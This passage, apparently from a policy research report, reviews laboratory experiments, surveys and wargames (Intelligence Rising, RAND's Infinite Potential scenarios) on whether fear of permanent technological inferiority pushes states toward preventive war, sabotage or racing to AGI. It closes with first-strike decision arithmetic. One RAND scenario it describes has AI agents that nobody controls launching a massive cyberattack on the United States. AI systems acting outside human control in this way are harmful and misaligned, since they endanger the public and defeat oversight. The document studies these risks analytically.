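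After every round, a computer randomly determined whether the game would continue. Half of the students played a short game, with a 30 percent chance of another round, and half played a long game, with a 70 percent chance. On average, a declining player would spend 0.4 rounds in the weaker position in the short game and 2.3 in the long one. Fearon's model predicts that the declining player will reject any first offer in the long game but accept 73 percent of the resource in the short one.

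Each student played every other student in the session once, and then all of them again. The second time, declining players rejected 63 percent of first offers in the long game and 51 percent in the short one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70 percent of the resource, which declining players rejected 61 percent of the time in the long game and 35 percent in the short one. The first time, the overall rejection rates in the two games had been almost identical, so the students seem to have learned from experience to worry about the future.

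This experiment comes close to testing fear of eclipse, because the students differed in how long they could expect their weakness to last. But a longer game also gives the winner of the lottery more time to enjoy the resource, so a student might have rejected a good offer because they hoped to win, not because they feared lasting weakness.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show that hope of future gains can lead players to fight even when neither is in decline. They paired 72 students as equals. Each round was worth 100 points to the pair. If they shared it, each got 50 and spent 30 on arms, leaving 20. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked the winner. The winner took all 100 points in every later round and no longer needed to spend any on arms, while the loser got nothing.

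| Chance of another round | Average value of sharing | Average value of fighting | Players who chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

A player who mainly feared losing everything should have shared, since fighting brought an even chance of that outcome. Striking first gave no advantage, because the odds were even whoever chose to fight. The students apparently fought because they thought a lasting victory was worth the gamble. If leaders reason the same way, the belief that the winner of an AI race will keep its lead could be dangerous even among governments that are not afraid.

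The result may depend partly on how much damage a fight does. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the damage was fixed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which reports an experiment that builds on theirs, argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage grows with the players' arms. Heavily armed states are closer to this case than to one with fixed damage.

### What makes a declining player hold back

The most thorough test of preventive war is *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), in which 470 students in Nanjing played seven versions of a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens, and a declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and gives the winner all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second.

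Attacking immediately is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has little reason to offer anything in the second, when it is stronger. A declining player who cares only about money should therefore attack immediately, and the table shows how many did.

| Version | Attacks in the first stage |
|---|---|
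| Basic game | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance is 70% instead of 80% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise for the second stage is binding | 44.3% |
| Players can send each other messages for two minutes first | 28.9% |
| The same two players meet in all 20 rounds | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens instead of 5 | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token instead of 5 | 71.8% |

Declining players were right to distrust rising players, who offered less than half a token out of 10 on average when the basic game reached the second stage. Non-binding promises about the second stage did not affect whether the declining player attacked, as the theory of the commitment problem predicts.

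The effect of decline itself is harder to infer from these results. In the second version, theory predicts that nobody will attack, because fighting is worth only 9 tokens and the rising player can match that. Attacks became less common, but this version lowered the declining player's current chance of winning and left its future chance at 30 percent. Some players may have held back because their odds in a fight were worse, rather than because they had less to fear from waiting.

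Binding promises are a cleaner test because they do not change the odds of winning. They reduced attacks by about 12 percentage points. The reduction might have been larger if rising players had promised enough, but in 42 percent of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens that a fight was worth. Declining players attacked 60 percent of the time after these low offers and 32 percent of the time after better ones.

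Almost a third of declining players chose to fight even when the offer was binding and adequate. The commitment problem cannot explain those attacks. Some players may have liked the gamble or misunderstood their interests, and others may have wanted to punish an offer they considered unfair. An experimenter who had run only the basic game might have blamed all the fighting on fear of decline.

Talking helped more than binding promises did, although players could not be held to what they said. Many pairs used their two minutes to agree on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that diplomacy can help a rising and a declining power avoid war, but warn against expecting too much from it. An equal split is also easier to find when two players are dividing 20 tokens than when two governments disagree about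 what AI will be worth.

Two of the same economists have since registered another experiment, closer to current disputes over technology trade. In Dong and Huang (2026), *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, trade makes both players richer but speeds up the shift in power, and the declining player can impose sanctions to slow the shift. Dong and Huang expect moderate trade to be more dangerous than extensive trade, because the threat of sanctions is severe enough under extensive trade to restrain the rising player. The registration contains hypotheses but no results.

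### The player who is ahead

In the nuclear age, the state that considered a preventive attack was often the one that still had the advantage. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), an earlier experiment, found a similar pattern. It paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. They earned money from simple lotteries and could spend AU$1 a round on a "token" that worked like a rocket. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to "deactivate" the other. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90 percent of later earnings. If the two had equal numbers, the strike ruined both, and an attacker with fewer rockets ruined only itself.

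Striking brought no profit, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would have bought no rockets and not attacked each other. In the basic version, though, 13 of 29 games ended in a strike. One player got ahead in 17 games, and in nine of those the leader struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead.

The economists then gave one player in each pair a head start of half a rocket, so that the two could never be equal. The share of pairs in which a player struck rose from 45 to 70 percent. The player who started ahead launched 17 of the 21 strikes, and nine of those 17 came in the first round. These players could gain only safety from a rival who might overtake them by striking, which fits Burdette and Demelash's expectation that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. But the game exaggerates the pattern, because its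 rules gave a player who was behind no useful way to attack.

Most strikes in this version happened when the players were only half a rocket apart. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A leader could lose a narrow advantage in a single round, but a wider one gave it time to see whether the other player started to arm.

Trade made strikes much less common. When players with the same unequal start could also bargain over AU$7 in every round, 27 percent of pairs ended in a strike. A player who destroyed the other lost a trading partner. Nearly all pairs divided the money equally, but trade did not reduce spending on rockets.

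In another version, players started level but could not see each other's rockets. Only three of 29 pairs ended in a strike, one of them by mistake, although Kreps's argument about uncertainty suggests that this version should have been more dangerous. Nobody could be sure of surviving an attack, so hardly anyone attacked. The result is reassuring about a rival whose ability to retaliate is uncertain. It is less relevant to Kreps's main worry, a rival that may be about to gain a permanent lead, because players in this game could keep pace by buying a rocket every round.

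### Fear without greed

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game, played in Japan, that separates fear from the hope of gain more neatly than most of these games do. Two players each received 1,500 yen and were shown a red button. Pressing it brought no profit. It cost the player 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other player's button. If neither player pressed within a minute, both kept all their money.

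Almost half of the players pressed the button when both players' buttons worked, but only one player in 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. Spite would have led people to press in both cases, so most of those who pressed when both buttons worked must have feared that the other player would press first.

Whether restraint is the better choice in the game depends on what the other player does, although Simunovic's thesis describes it as clearly better. If two players are equally fast, pressing costs 100 yen and is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of being attacked above about 18 percent. The actual rate was far higher, so players had good reason to fear an attack. They faced the same problem as two countries that would both prefer a cautious AI race but do not trust each other to be cautious.

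In a later study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and cut the loss from being attacked to 500 yen. By the same calculation, a player should now press only if the chance of being attacked is above 33 percent. About 19 percent of the students pressed, less than half the proportion in the first experiment. The two experiments were run separately, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups, but it suggests that people attack less when they have less to lose from being attacked.

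The later study also grouped students by which of two painters they preferred, and students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own. A trivial difference between groups evidently does not create fear, though it may take a much larger difference to make two countries suspicious of each other.

These experiments support an important part of the claim, that fear alone can make people harm others for no gain. But the participants feared an attack within the next minute, so the experiments concern preemptive attack. A government that fears eclipse has more time and faces a less definite danger. It may therefore be calmer, or it may use the extra time to persuade itself to go to war.

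### Sabotage for a bigger prize

Economists have studied sabotage mainly because employers want to prevent it. If a company promotes its best salesperson, every candidate has a reason to hide information from the others. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) reproduced this problem with 336 students in Germany. In their main game, one student played an employer and three played workers, who competed for a winner's prize while the two losers each received a smaller one. Each worker chose how much effort to put in and how much to sabotage the other two. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money, and luck also affected the result.

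The employer could change the gap between the prizes without changing their total. In theory, sabotage should rise in proportion to the gap. If the gap doubles from 120 to 240, each worker's sabotage should double from 10 to 20 on a scale that ends at 50. Sabotage did increase with the gap, and so did honest effort. Raising the total paid to all three workers, with the gap unchanged, led them to work harder but had no effect on sabotage.

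The gap here corresponds to the difference between A and B in RAND's racing model, so the experiment suggests that fear of eclipse will make both speed and sabotage more tempting. It also suggests that making AI more valuable for everyone would not reduce the temptation unless it also narrowed the gap.

The analogy is weak in other ways. A worker who lost one round could win the next, so nobody faced permanent defeat. A saboteur risked only sabotage in return, whereas a government would risk a cyberattack on its power grid or a war. But the workers' losses were too small to make them desperate, and a frightened government might go much further than they did.

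Players sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage" than in the basic version, which only asked them to choose two numbers. Sabotage also fell when all four players could send messages, which they used to agree on equal prizes and higher output. The effect of the wording matters for other experiments because most use neutral terms such as "flip" or "deactivate". People might attack less often if the instructions called it war, although governments can also use euphemisms for what they do.

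Expecting sabotage can discourage people from competing at all, which is roughly what advocates of MAIM hope for. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which workers could interfere with the measurement of one another's performance. Workers who expected this interference put in less effort from the start. A government probably would not respond the same way, because a worker who gives up loses only a prize, while a government might think it was giving up its independence.

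### Speeding up or giving up

In many contest experiments, people who are far behind often reduce their effort, which economists call the discouragement effect. The claim that fear of eclipse drives instability assumes the opposite, that a state which falls behind will hurry.

A simple contest shows why. Two players compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If they are equally capable, each should spend 25. If the weaker player's money is only a quarter as effective as the stronger player's, the weaker one should cut its spending to 16, because an extra dollar buys it less chance of winning, and the stronger one can cut its spending to 16 too. If the weaker player's money is only a ninth as effective, both should spend 9.

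Fear of eclipse pushes in the opposite direction, because it makes losing worse and so raises the stake. If the stake doubles to 200, the player whose money is a quarter as effective should spend 32, more than an equal would have spent on the original prize. The player whose money is a ninth as effective should spend 18, still less than that equal. A frightened government that is slightly behind therefore has good reason to speed up, while one that is far behind may decide that competing is not worthwhile.

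Real players do not follow this logic closely. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a model of a patent race in which two competitors invest step by step towards a discovery. The model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower, but leaders in the experiment did not reliably do so. Players in many other contests spend much more than theory predicts, even when they have nothing to fear from losing except a smaller payment.

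The Australian arms race game gives some support to the idea of discouragement. Average spending on rockets fell from AU$7.22 to AU$2.43 when one player had an advantage that the other could never exactly cancel. But much of this drop occurred because strikes came earlier in that version and ended the buying. Among pairs that stayed at peace, spending still fell from AU$10.38 to AU$3.17, though Abbink and colleagues point out that these pairs may already have been unusually peaceful. Some weaker players may also have stopped buying rockets to avoid provoking an attack, rather than because they had lost hope of catching up.

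Acceleration in the strict sense means giving up safety, caution or diplomacy for speed, and none of these experiments measures it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes much closer, since it puts human players in a simplified AI race. As its title indicates, players who fell behind developed AI less safely.

This finding is compatible with discouragement, because a player pays for extra effort even if it loses, while skipping a safety test may cost it nothing unless something goes wrong. Skipping the test can therefore appeal most to a player who would otherwise lose. Similarly, a country too far behind to match its rival's spending might spend less on AI and still take more risks with it. Falling behind in a game is milder than expecting never to catch up, so the experiment tests the effect of a player's position more directly than it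 tests fear of eclipse.

### Public support for a strike

Leaders of democracies may hesitate to attack if voters would object. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks surveyed British and American adults about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the country was a democracy and told the others that it was not, then asked them all whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites.

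About 34 percent of British respondents and 53 percent of Americans supported an attack when the country was not a democracy, compared with about 21 and 42 percent when it was. Support was lower mainly because people felt less threatened by a democracy and had stronger moral objections to attacking one. Their views about an attack's cost or chance of success explained much less of the difference.

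Every version of the country was about to get nuclear weapons, so all respondents were considering the same shift in power, but their responses depended partly on what kind of country was rising. This agrees with the historical record, in which fear of a new weapon mattered most between states that were already hostile. It also implies that Americans would be more willing to attack a Chinese AI programme than a British one with the same capabilities.

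The country in the survey did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the result does not imply that half of Americans would support bombing data centres in China. People have had decades to learn why a new nuclear power might be dangerous, whereas an AI model is less familiar and has peaceful uses that most voters know better than its military ones. The survey also did not vary whether the country's new strength would be permanent.

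### From students to governments

Nearly all of these players were students, and many earned between US$10 and US$30 for about an hour. Their rates of attack are therefore a poor guide to how often governments would attack. For example, 57 percent of students fought in a game in Nanjing, but this does not show that war between a rising and a declining power is more likely than not. Differences between versions of a game are more useful, because boredom, inexperience and small stakes affect every version in much the same way.

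Experienced leaders might follow the logic of preventive war more closely than students do. Tingley found the predicted pattern mainly after players had practised, and suggests that officials used to shifts in power might show it sooner. Students who played the game after a lecture on repeated games were about 9 percent more likely to reject first offers than classmates who played before it, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. If expertise makes people more sensitive to future decline, experiments on students could understate the danger.

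Governments decide in groups, and evidence on how groups respond to fear is mixed. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk) found that the wish to protect one's own group can lead people to attack another group first. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports that in a group version of the red button game, a possible threat from the other side made players intensely afraid but did not change how often they attacked. The players also felt intense hope, which may have offset the fear. Officials who fear a rival's AI programme may similarly hope that it will fail or that talks will succeed.

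No experiment can reproduce nuclear retaliation, which is the largest difference between the laboratory and the world. Even in the version of the preventive war game where war cost the most, an attack in the first stage was worth 7 tokens on average to the attacker, whereas a nuclear war could leave the attacker worse off than surrender would. Attacks in that version fell close to zero in the later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer all they could. The experiment cannot show what would happen if losses were hundreds of times larger, but the trend gives no reason to expect more fighting.

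The same comparison is less reassuring about sabotage. When an attack cost almost nothing, 72 percent of declining players attacked, and a generous offer no longer made much difference. A cyberattack that its victim could not trace would be closer to this version of the game than to the one with expensive attacks, provided the attacker was right to expect no consequences.

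## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or their advisers, learn about a crisis and decide what to do. Other players or an umpire usually determine what happens next. Armed forces have long trained officers this way, and researchers also use wargames to explore situations that have no close precedent, such as a race to AGI. The players often know more about the subject than the students in laboratory experiments do, and they have to explain their choices to one another.

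Wargames can reveal options and motives that a theorist might miss, but not how likely a government is to act on them. A report in The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion force faced defeat in twelve games, and in seven of them the China team recommended using nuclear weapons. The American team then withdrew in two games, while in three others it struck back in a way that led to global catastrophe. According to the report, nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from these results. The games were not a random sample of such crises, since the designers chose the war and recruited the players. Even if they had been, seven out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 85 percent.

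In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction between games that explore how the parts of a problem relate and games that compare decisions under different conditions. Testing whether fear of eclipse drives instability requires the second kind, but the AI games with the fullest published results were built for exploration or teaching.

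### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that three of them helped design and ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play, two as governments (normally the United States and China) and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

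Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the projects on a chart of future technologies. Teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's and can keep moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. "Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the chart. Any team that builds it must roll to find out whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone.

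When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own effort into making AI more capable and left safety until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team in any game delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

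The rules explain some of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the race between firms is partly an assumption. The approaching end of the game probably mattered too. In RAND's repeated racing model, countries hold back because rushing now would hurt them later, but that deterrent disappears on the last turn of a game. Some teams did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better.

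Governments entered the race mainly through companies. In most games they backed domestic firms with money, contracts or partnerships, and in a large minority they competed directly, which often meant nationalising a firm first. A government that funds research is not yet accelerating in the strict sense, and the companies may have hurried simply because they wanted to win. Intelligence Rising is therefore better evidence of what governments do when they are losing than of why races begin.

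### What governments did when they fell behind

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government allied with a company, either China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint of the study that the loser of a race used "military actions" to keep the winner from deploying its AI.

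That phrase covers very different acts. In the example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to success and launch a cyber operation to halt its research or steal the results. This is sabotage or theft, and far less drastic than a missile strike. In other games, players mobilised troops, used autonomous weapons and, in a few, fired nuclear weapons. The researchers do not count hacking and armed force separately, so the games support the prediction of sabotage more firmly than that of preventive attack. Players seemed to think that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than armed force.

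The facilitators' account of the attackers' motives fits fear of eclipse well. The facilitators often saw a leader with a very strong safety programme fail at the end because a state that was behind started a conflict. Those attackers feared that the leader's AI would permanently lock in its power and values. If they had feared only an accident, the leader's safety work should have reassured them. But in other games, two American companies raced each other, neglected safety and provoked an attack from China. In those games, China may have feared losing control of AI at least as much as American dominance.

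Military conflict did not improve the final outcome in any game, and it usually made safe deployment less likely by destroying data centres, scattering researchers and interrupting safety work. It also gave the survivors a strong reason to rush their AI into deployment. Preventive attack, which is one response to fear of eclipse, therefore led to acceleration, which is another.

Taiwan's chip factories were a different reason for war. In about a third of the more recent games, the China team cared mainly about computing power in its dealings with Taiwan, and it invaded to take over the factories. The invasions set Western companies back considerably, though disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it. A country might seize chip factories because it fears permanent inferiority, but it might equally do so because chips are valuable.

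Players often fought over a lead that turned out not to exist. More than one team frequently reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, partly because theft was so common. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft could erase the research lead in a single move. A government that attacked because it expected to be left behind forever might have caught up within minutes of play. This matches the history of technologies that spies could copy, although it also partly reflects the designers' choice of how easy to make theft.

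### Promises between rivals

Running the games convinced the facilitators that the best outcomes often require states with opposed ideologies to guarantee each other's survival and independence. Without such an agreement, a country that is behind may see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. But a country could break its promise once it had the most powerful AI, which is the commitment problem again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think preventing this would take technical safeguards inside the AI systems and inspectors to check that developers had installed them.

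Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder the more effort the players had put into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial AI research cheated. Talks in the last minutes of a game mostly failed, and agreements reached in haste often collapsed into conflict. Results were best when players had recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns.

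This somewhat supports the idea that communication helps, as it did in the Nanjing experiment on preventive war. But players of Intelligence Rising had to agree on who would control a technology that might make one of them supreme, and they could cheat without anyone noticing.

### RAND's exercises

The Infinite Potential exercises, which Predd and colleagues run at RAND, are shorter and require less of their players. Rich Girven of RAND reported in 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

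| | Intelligence Rising | Infinite Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 to 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Players in a session | Usually 8 to 12, but 20 to 60 at conferences | 10 to 16 |
| Roles | Two governments and two companies | Usually the US president's senior security advisers |
| Opponent | Other players | A scenario written in advance |
| Players' task | Win, while avoiding a shared disaster | Recommend a course of action |

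The RAND players need no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs a meeting, where an expert briefs the group on the crisis. The players discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up and advise the president, then do so again after a second round of news. Notetakers record the discussion. Some players have relevant experience. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, covers ten sessions about an AI-designed virus, with 119 players, including senior government officials.

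Predd and colleagues ran Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to fear of eclipse, six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Many players responded by recommending more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Most of these recommendations are ordinary competition rather than acceleration in the strict sense. Other options would have helped American AI but could have made relations with China less stable. How seriously players considered these depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain, and those who believed in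 a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice.

Players' attitudes to the technology also affected how they responded to the same intelligence report. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. This resembles the racing models, in which a country rushes only if it thinks losing would be very bad and the shared danger is tolerable.

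The players questioned whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company's claim was true. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Belief in such an advantage is supposed to make governments reckless, so the players' request for evidence is mildly encouraging, though real leaders might not wait for the answer.

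In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, some players supported acquiring or disrupting a rival's AI model. Stealing a model closes the gap between two countries, so a government that succeeds has less reason to attack, whereas disrupting it gives the rival a motive to retaliate. In Intelligence Rising, too, one cyber operation could serve either purpose, and the victim might not know which one the intruder intended.

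Four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which Predd and colleagues also describe, suggest that misunderstandings of this kind could be dangerous. Players faced a massive cyberattack on the United States without knowing who was responsible. They favoured very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an out-of-control AI system, and some of those responses ruled out others. In the second round, players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. A president who had already retaliated against China would have punished the wrong party. The scenario did not involve a race, but a state already afraid of its rival's AI would presumably be quick to blame that rival.

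### Why the two sets of games differ

Players in both sets of games were drawn to sabotage or theft, but open force against a rival's AI programme is prominent only in the accounts of Intelligence Rising. The historical record is much closer to RAND's results, since governments have sabotaged rivals' programmes fairly often but have been very reluctant to bomb the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state.

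The difference probably comes largely from the rules. Players of Intelligence Rising can win, and a government can do so by accumulating military or cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this makes the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning one team's gain is another's loss. A team that is about to lose gains nothing by holding back, while a desperate attack might succeed on a lucky roll. Two Moonshots has no winners or losers. An American company also appears to be ahead in the second round, so the players are not clearly in the position of a government facing eclipse.

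Players in both games face no real consequences for their mistakes. Someone who starts a nuclear war in Intelligence Rising suffers no harm from it, and a RAND player who gives reckless advice never sees an enemy respond. American officials in 1963 and 1964 spent months studying how China might retaliate, and that did much to restrain them. Games probably understate such restraint. A few pressures work in the opposite direction. A senior official playing in front of colleagues may want to look sensible, and a real leader under attack from political opponents may not be free to act that way.

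Both games also start with a race under way or about to begin. Players of Two Moonshots hear in the first few minutes that China is trying to reach AGI within a year. They cannot discover that China mostly wants to use AI throughout its economy, as some analysts believe, or that no sprint is taking place. The games can therefore help explain how people behave in a race, but they provide little evidence about whether fear would start one.

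### Who plays and who designs

RAND's players in these scenarios considered the crisis from the US government's perspective. Intelligence Rising was played more often in Britain (21 games) than in the United States (seven), with eight games entirely online, but it was almost entirely Western. Most participants came through personal contacts among people interested in AI risk, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take that risk very seriously.

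The players' backgrounds matter most when interpreting the China team. Its players typically worked closely with the Chinese technology company and gave safety at least as much attention as the American government did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many participants were more comfortable playing Western leaders, and that players who felt confident in a role did not necessarily play it accurately. Americans even had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The China team's behaviour is therefore evidence of what educated Westerners imagine Chinese leaders would do. If Chinese officials see less to fear in second place, as Mazarr suggests, these games would exaggerate the danger of a Chinese attack.

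RAND's format can be used with other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. Because the sessions focused on those topics, they do not show how Europeans would react to an AI race. Sessions with former Chinese officials would be even more useful, but much harder to arrange.

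The designers' expectations are another possible source of bias. The three people who ran Intelligence Rising had helped design it, decided how players' moves turned out, and then drew the lessons from it. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and otherwise relied mainly on memory and on reports for some of their clients. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any games, organised the process, and each of the three first listed lessons separately. But the three had exchanged experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

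They are open about these limits and say they want the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to put it in front of members of the Trump administration to help them see the need for coordination. That is a reasonable use of a teaching game, but a game meant to persuade people that races are dangerous will tend to portray them that way. The facilitators also report that their own fear of a military conflict over AI grew during these years. Their players were meanwhile becoming more knowledgeable about AI risk and steering the games towards the problems of racing, so it is hard to tell whether the facilitators' fear grew because the games revealed a real danger or because the players had changed.

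Frelinger and Mueller treat the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as dangerous in their Rideout strategy. Six months earlier, Predd and colleagues had linked that expectation to more aggressive advice in Two Moonshots. Both may well be right, but they are not entirely independent evidence because both come from RAND.

### Changing what players believe

Everyone in Two Moonshots received the same scenario and brought their own views of first-mover advantage, so hawkish personalities, rather than fear, could explain the pattern. A game could separate the two effects by giving different groups different beliefs about that advantage.

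Six sessions would be too few for such a test. Suppose RAND told three groups that a Chinese lead would last and three that it would fade, and that three of the six recommended harsh measures for unrelated reasons. One time in 20, all three would by chance be the groups told that the lead would last. Counting individual players doesn't help, because people in the same room influence one another. Even if the effect were large, with harsh measures recommended by 70 percent of groups told the lead would last and 30 percent of the others, a researcher would need about 24 groups of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Predd and colleagues say they will look for trends once they have enough sessions of a scenario.

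RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, varies what players believe about AI timelines. If RAND assigns these beliefs at random, and groups that expect AGI soon choose riskier policies than groups that expect it later, it will be harder to attribute the difference to the players' personalities.

Fear of eclipse depends on how long a government expects a rival's lead to last, as well as on when it expects AGI to arrive. A government can believe that a rival will reach AGI next year and still expect to catch up the year after. In the repeated racing model, an early arrival tempts countries to rush even when nothing else changes, so researchers who vary only the timeline could mistake impatience for fear of eclipse. A better design would vary the two beliefs independently, so that some groups expect AGI soon but a brief lead, and others expect it late but a permanent lead. This would take no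 more sessions than testing one belief, because each session would count towards both comparisons. About 48 sessions would be enough, slightly fewer than RAND held in the year that Girven describes.

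## Shortened decision time in crises

Rushed decisions are dangerous whatever the cause, but fear of technological eclipse causes only some of them. Players in a RAND game had two hours to advise a fictional president about AGI, while a president whose warning systems reported incoming missiles would have only a few minutes to decide.

Leaders who fear eclipse hurry because they think a rival's lead is about to become permanent. Fear of a surprise attack rushes decisions over days or minutes, and it doesn't depend on who leaders think will be stronger in ten years. Machines that act or produce reports faster than people can check them can also lead a government to decide hastily, even if it isn't afraid.

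Asking what would have slowed the government down helps to tell these causes apart. Proof that the rival's lead would be brief should calm a government that fears eclipse, while missiles that can survive an attack should calm one that fears a surprise attack. An officer whose computer has mistaken a flock of birds for a bomber needs a second source and time to consult it, and neither of the other remedies would help. The causes can also operate together, as in 1914, when German generals feared both Russia's long-term growth and the speed of its mobilisation.

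### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can frighten each other into fighting. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

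Suppose peace is worth 1 to a government, striking first is worth f, and being struck first is worth 0. If the rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth 1 − p on average, while striking is worth f, assuming the strike comes in time. Striking is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 1 − f. If f is 0.6, the government should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 40 percent. If new weapons make a first strike more effective and raise f to 0.9, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent would then do better to strike, even though neither side has become more hostile.

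The rival is making the same calculation, which can make an attack more likely. Suppose f is 0.9 and each government sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack regardless, through accident or bad judgment. That is below the 10 percent threshold for striking first. But suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the other leader is more nervous and would strike at any risk above 4 percent. The chance of an attack is then 5 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 95 percent, or 14.5 percent, so even a calm leader should now strike. If f were 0.6, the threshold would be 40 percent and a calm leader would still wait.

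Extra time helps because leaders can use it to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose f is 0.9 and an alarm means a 20 percent chance of an attack. By this arithmetic, a leader who has to decide at once should strike, even though four out of five such strikes would hit a rival that was not attacking. With ten more minutes, the leader could consult a second sensor that always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in ten. Out of 100 such alarms, the sensor would confirm the 20 real attacks and 8 of the 80 false alarms, so a leader who struck only after confirmation would start 8 needless wars instead of 80.

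Fear of eclipse makes peace less attractive. If leaders expect to end up at a rival's mercy, they might value peace at only v, a number below 1. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)v, and striking is better when p is greater than 1 − f/v. The table shows how likely an attack must be before striking is better than waiting.

| Value of peace (v) | f = 0.6 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 5% |
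| 0.8 | 25% | Strikes anyway |
| 0.7 | 14% | Strikes anyway |

A government that fears eclipse therefore needs less evidence of an attack before it strikes. When f exceeds v, it needs no evidence at all, so its attack is preventive rather than preemptive.

Between states with a second-strike capability, though, f is tiny. If it is 0.05, even a government that values peace at only 0.7 should wait until it is about 93 percent sure of being attacked. AI would make such states quick to strike first only if it made a first strike look much more effective, or made peace look hardly better than nuclear war.

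### The Soviet war scare of 1983

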